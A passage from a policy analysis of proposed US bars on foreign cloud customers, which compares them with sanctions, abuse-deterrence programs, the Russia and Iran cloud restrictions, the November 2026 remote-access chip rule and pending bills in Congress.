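European customers had begun to worry about losing American cloud services before Commerce had used this power. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to his Microsoft email after Trump sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had not suspended services to the court, but the report made the danger seem more real to governments that run their offices on American software.

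Microsoft had tried to calm such fears a few weeks earlier, on April 30, 2025, by promising to fight any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, in court if necessary. Commerce could therefore expect a lawsuit from one of the largest providers if it barred a European country. The promise does not cover customers in Africa, Asia or Latin America.

In 2025, half of the German companies using cloud services told Bitkom, a trade association, that US policy was forcing them to rethink their cloud strategy. In January 2026, the European Parliament called for Europe to reduce its dependence on foreign technology.

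These reactions were to American policy in general, not to special measures, which probably few European customers have heard of. A bar on a small territory outside Europe might not change many minds, especially if Washington had already embargoed it. A bar on a country with normal trade relations would be more alarming, because it would show that customers could lose their servers because of what strangers in the same country did.

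### What Commerce left out of its estimate

The Bureau of Industry and Security left all of this lost business out of its cost estimate for the 2024 proposal, which ranged from about $270,000 to $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide partly because the Bureau assumed 25 affected companies for the low estimate and 1,837 for the high one, a figure that includes every telecommunications reseller in the United States.

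The estimate has seven items: learning about the rule, writing a customer identification program, running it, updating it, certifying it each year, educating foreign resellers, and processing reports from resellers and on AI training. Running and updating the programs account for 84 percent of the high total. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition considers even these figures far too low. The bureau allowed 20 minutes and $39 for each identity check, whereas banks in a 2022 survey reported spending $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. Bank reviews are probably much more thorough, so this comparison may overstate the bureau's error.

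That dispute concerns KYC, and settling it would not help estimate the cost of a jurisdiction-wide bar. The bureau did not count revenue lost from closed accounts or customers lost to foreign rivals, and it put no dollar value on the benefits. One reason may be that these effects can't be estimated without knowing which country a bar covers, but the bureau could have worked through an example.

Even a rough estimate shows that the omission matters. If each lawful account in the invented country above brought in $1,000 a year, barring that country alone would cost American providers $49.9 million a year in revenue. That is more than the bureau's high estimate for any of its seven items except running and updating the identification programs.

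## Narrower measures and other legal tools

A jurisdiction-wide bar could close the accounts of attackers whom the government has not identified, which no narrower tool can do. Where the government can name the reseller or the attacker, other tools would achieve most of what the bar would and cut off far fewer lawful customers. The Treasury can already use one of these tools, sanctions on individual companies, without waiting for Commerce to finish its rule.

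### Milder special measures

Order 13984 lets Commerce put conditions on accounts instead of banning them. For instance, Commerce could let resellers in a country keep their American servers only if they verify their customers and answer requests for records within a few days. Commerce would still have to find a significant number of offenders there, but honest customers could keep their service by passing a check. Such conditions would also restore, one country at a time, the reseller checks that Order 14110 had called for.

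Commerce already uses similar conditions in its export controls. A January 2026 licensing policy in the Federal Register requires buyers of certain AI chips in China to run "rigorous" KYC checks to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. Such conditions are hard to enforce because a reseller can promise checks and not carry them out. The 2024 proposal would let the Bureau of Industry and Security obtain a copy of any foreign reseller's identification program within 10 days, but the copy would not show whether the reseller followed it. Conditions on resellers would also not affect attackers who rent directly from US providers.

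Commerce could instead confine a measure to one region, as the United States has done with embargoes. Since December 2014 it has barred most exports of services to Crimea while trade with the rest of Ukraine continued, and in February 2022 it added the Russian-backed "people's republics" in Donetsk and Luhansk. A regional measure would spare most of a country's customers but would be easier to evade than a national one. Internet addresses can usually be used to identify a customer's country but are much less reliable for identifying the province, and an attacker could give a billing address just outside the region. The best target would be a territory with its own hosting companies, since they would have to move their business to avoid the measure.

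A person-specific measure is the narrowest, because it would affect only the target and, if the target is a reseller, its customers.

### Abuse-deterrence programs

Cloud companies could also look for signs of attacks instead of asking who their customers are. Under section 7.306 of the 2024 proposal, a provider could earn an exemption from the KYC duty by running an abuse-deterrence program, a written plan for spotting and stopping misuse of its servers. The provider would list "red flags", such as suspicious identity documents, odd account activity or a complaint from a victim, and set up ways to detect them. It could respond by watching the account, contacting the customer, restricting payment methods, closing the account or calling the police. The board or a senior manager would have to approve the plan.

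When deciding whether to exempt a provider, Commerce would consider how well the provider supervises its resellers, whether it helps investigators, and whether it has joined a consortium in which companies share warning signs without exposing customers' data.

Such a program responds to behavior, so unlike a bar on a country, it can catch a foreign attacker who poses as an American or hijacks an American's account.

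The Institute for Security and Technology argued in 2024 that Commerce should make these programs the norm and KYC the fallback. Like NSTAC, it expected KYC to encourage attackers to pose as Americans, and added that this could give providers a false sense of security. The institute also thought a consortium might become useful enough for providers in Europe and other allied countries to join voluntarily, leaving attackers fewer foreign hosts to move to. It asked Commerce to suspend the KYC deadline while a provider built a program in good faith, and to publish minimum standards, because companies unsure of approval might choose KYC instead.

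The argument is sensible, but the institute gave no figures on how much abuse these programs stop, and it drew its views partly from the industry that would have to comply. A program would probably help least at a host that earns a lot from abusive customers and does not want to find them. An exemption could also make a later bar harder to carry out, because the exempt provider might never have verified where its foreign customers live. That may be why the Bureau of Industry and Security reserved the right to revoke an exemption to impose a special measure.

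### Sanctions on one reseller

The Treasury has already used sanctions against the kind of reseller that Order 13984 raised concerns about. On May 29, 2025, it sanctioned Funnull Technology, a Philippines-based company, and its administrator, Liu Lizhi, a Chinese national. It accused Funnull of buying IP addresses in bulk from major cloud companies around the world and selling them to criminals, who used them to host fake cryptocurrency investment sites. According to the Treasury, Funnull was linked to most such sites reported to the FBI, and American victims had reported losing more than $200 million.

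Providers had been trying to remove Funnull one account at a time. In January 2025 the security company Silent Push reported that Funnull had rented more than 1,200 IP addresses from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft. The two companies had taken down nearly all of them, but Funnull was acquiring new ones every few weeks.

The sanctions rely on Obama's 2015 order and therefore on the same national emergency as special measures. They took effect immediately, freezing any property Funnull and Liu have in the United States and forbidding Americans to do business with them or with any company in which they own half or more.

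Sanctions can also cover conduct that special measures might not. The Treasury can sanction people who use computers to steal money on a large scale. Order 13984 covers only activity that compromises computer systems or data, and a fake investment site that persuades someone to send money does not obviously do that. To use special measures against Funnull, Commerce might have had to rely instead on the accusation that it bought a code library used by many websites and altered it to redirect their visitors.

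A person-specific measure would give Commerce a milder option than a freeze. If a reseller had thousands of lawful customers and a few criminal ones, Commerce could order it to check its customers, while a freeze might destroy the business.

Sanctions still depend on companies noticing who their customers are. In July 2025 the journalist Brian Krebs reported that Liu still had accounts with several American technology companies, including Facebook, GitHub and PayPal. Targets also change their names. On July 1, 2025, the Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian host that it accused of serving ransomware gangs. On November 19 it sanctioned Hypercore, a British company that it said was a front to which Aeza had moved its network. A bar on Russia would not have stopped a move to Britain either, so the case supports quick updates to the sanctions list more than a wider ban.

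### Country-wide cloud limits on Russia and Iran

The Treasury has also restricted cloud services to whole countries, for reasons that had little to do with rented attack servers. The exceptions it made show how hard it would be to write good exceptions to a special measure.

The Treasury issued a determination on Russia on June 12, 2024, that took effect three months later. It bars Americans from supplying anyone located in Russia with IT consulting and design services. It also bars them from supplying support and cloud services there for software used to manage a business, such as its accounts and supply chains, or to design and manufacture products. The determination exempts companies in Russia that Americans own or control. A separate license continued to allow services for ordinary internet communication, including email, social networking and web hosting.

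A jurisdiction-wide special measure would use the same location test but would have no exemption for American-owned companies. Commerce could add that exemption fairly easily. Limiting the measure to certain software in the same way would be much harder, because an IaaS provider rents out computing capacity and may not know what the customer runs on it, whereas a company that sells accounting software online knows what it is selling.

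The United States first banned nearly all American services to Iran, and the Treasury added exceptions over time. General License D-1, issued in 2014, allowed services for personal communication. On September 23, 2022, as the Iranian government cut internet access during protests over the death of Mahsa Amini, the Treasury replaced it with General License D-2. The new license added social media, video calls, online maps and other services, along with the cloud services that support them. It also dropped the word "personal", because companies had struggled to verify the purpose of a communication.

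Iran's experience suggests that an exception for chat or email is of limited use if the servers those services run on remain barred. It also suggests that providers cannot reliably tell good uses from bad and tend to refuse everyone when in doubt. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, restricted Iranian accounts in 2019 and fully restored them only in January 2021, after obtaining its own license from the Treasury. A broad exception would keep more dissidents and students online, but attackers could use it too. Commerce would face this trade-off in any country it barred. The better its exceptions protected ordinary users, the less the bar would add to measures against named attackers.

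### The November 2026 remote-access rule

Commerce's newest control on cloud computing addresses a different problem, Chinese companies' use of AI chips that they are not allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that since November 2023 exporters have needed a license to send such chips to a company headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, even if the chips are going elsewhere. But the company could rent the same chips in someone else's data center. The bureau had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

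The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires anyone who exports advanced chips, moves them between foreign countries or transfers them within one to get a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center supplying "significant" computing to covered companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. There are more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

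Commerce will decide applications case by case. A data center that begins supplying covered companies after it receives the chips also needs a license. One that was already supplying them must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that shops and social networks use to choose what to show people.

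"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than companies use to train leading AI models. The total covers one data center or several "linked" ones that share work and data as a single system. An operator could perhaps stay below the threshold by spreading covered customers across sites that are not linked.

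The rule probably does not reach data centers in the United States, because its license requirement applies only when someone exports chips, reexports them or transfers them within a foreign country. Moving a chip from a US warehouse to a data center in Virginia is none of these. Although the bureau writes of data centers "wherever located", its summary refers to "overseas" data centers, and its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), refers to data centers "in third countries". This rule therefore apparently does not stop a Chinese company from renting advanced chips in Virginia. American sites might matter indirectly if they are linked to foreign ones and count toward the same total.

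The rule and a jurisdiction-wide special measure would therefore cover quite different customers and machines:

| | Jurisdiction-wide special measure | Remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Finding of a significant number of resellers or attackers misusing US IaaS | Knowledge that advanced chips will supply significant computing to covered companies |
| Customers | Foreign persons located in the named jurisdiction | Companies whose headquarters, or whose parent's headquarters, are in an arms-embargoed country or Macau |
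| What it restricts | Accounts with US providers, even for small servers | Exports and foreign transfers of advanced chips |
| Data centers in the US | Covered | Apparently not covered |
| In force | No | Yes |

A bar on China would miss the Singapore office of a Chinese AI company, which the remote-access rule would cover. The bar would apply to a student in Shanghai who rents a small server, but the rule would not. The bureau lists cyber-espionage among the reasons for the rule because powerful AI models can help hackers, but most attackers need only an ordinary server, well below the rule's threshold.

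The rule also puts some pressure on whole countries. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk of diversion, though companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. Commerce has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further license requirements. Commerce can therefore press a government to police its data centers without cutting off cloud services to all its residents.

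### Reactions and bills in Congress

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. In an early reaction, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

The law firm Morrison Foerster called the bureau's assertions about the legal status of earlier data center deals "significant but contestable". Companies that relied on the 2009 opinion have reason to contest them. Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue the rule without first taking comments, but will accept comments until January 19, 2027. That law also exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, so it would be harder for a data center operator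 to challenge the rule in court than for a cloud provider to challenge a special measure.

The Remote Access Security Act would go further by giving Commerce express authority to control remote access. Commerce could then require a license when a foreign person uses a controlled chip over the internet, even if the chip never leaves the United States. The bill would close the gap for chips located in the United States, but it covers only access to controlled technology, so it would not replace special measures against attackers who use ordinary servers.

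Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it in June 2026, mainly out of concern about Chinese access to AI chips. If the reports also covered hacking, they could give Commerce evidence for cases against particular resellers, but a provider that preferred not to know about its customers could stay silent.

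The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, by 369 to 22. The Senate appears not to have voted on it. An earlier version passed the House in September 2024 but expired with that Congress. The current bill will also expire unless it becomes law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.
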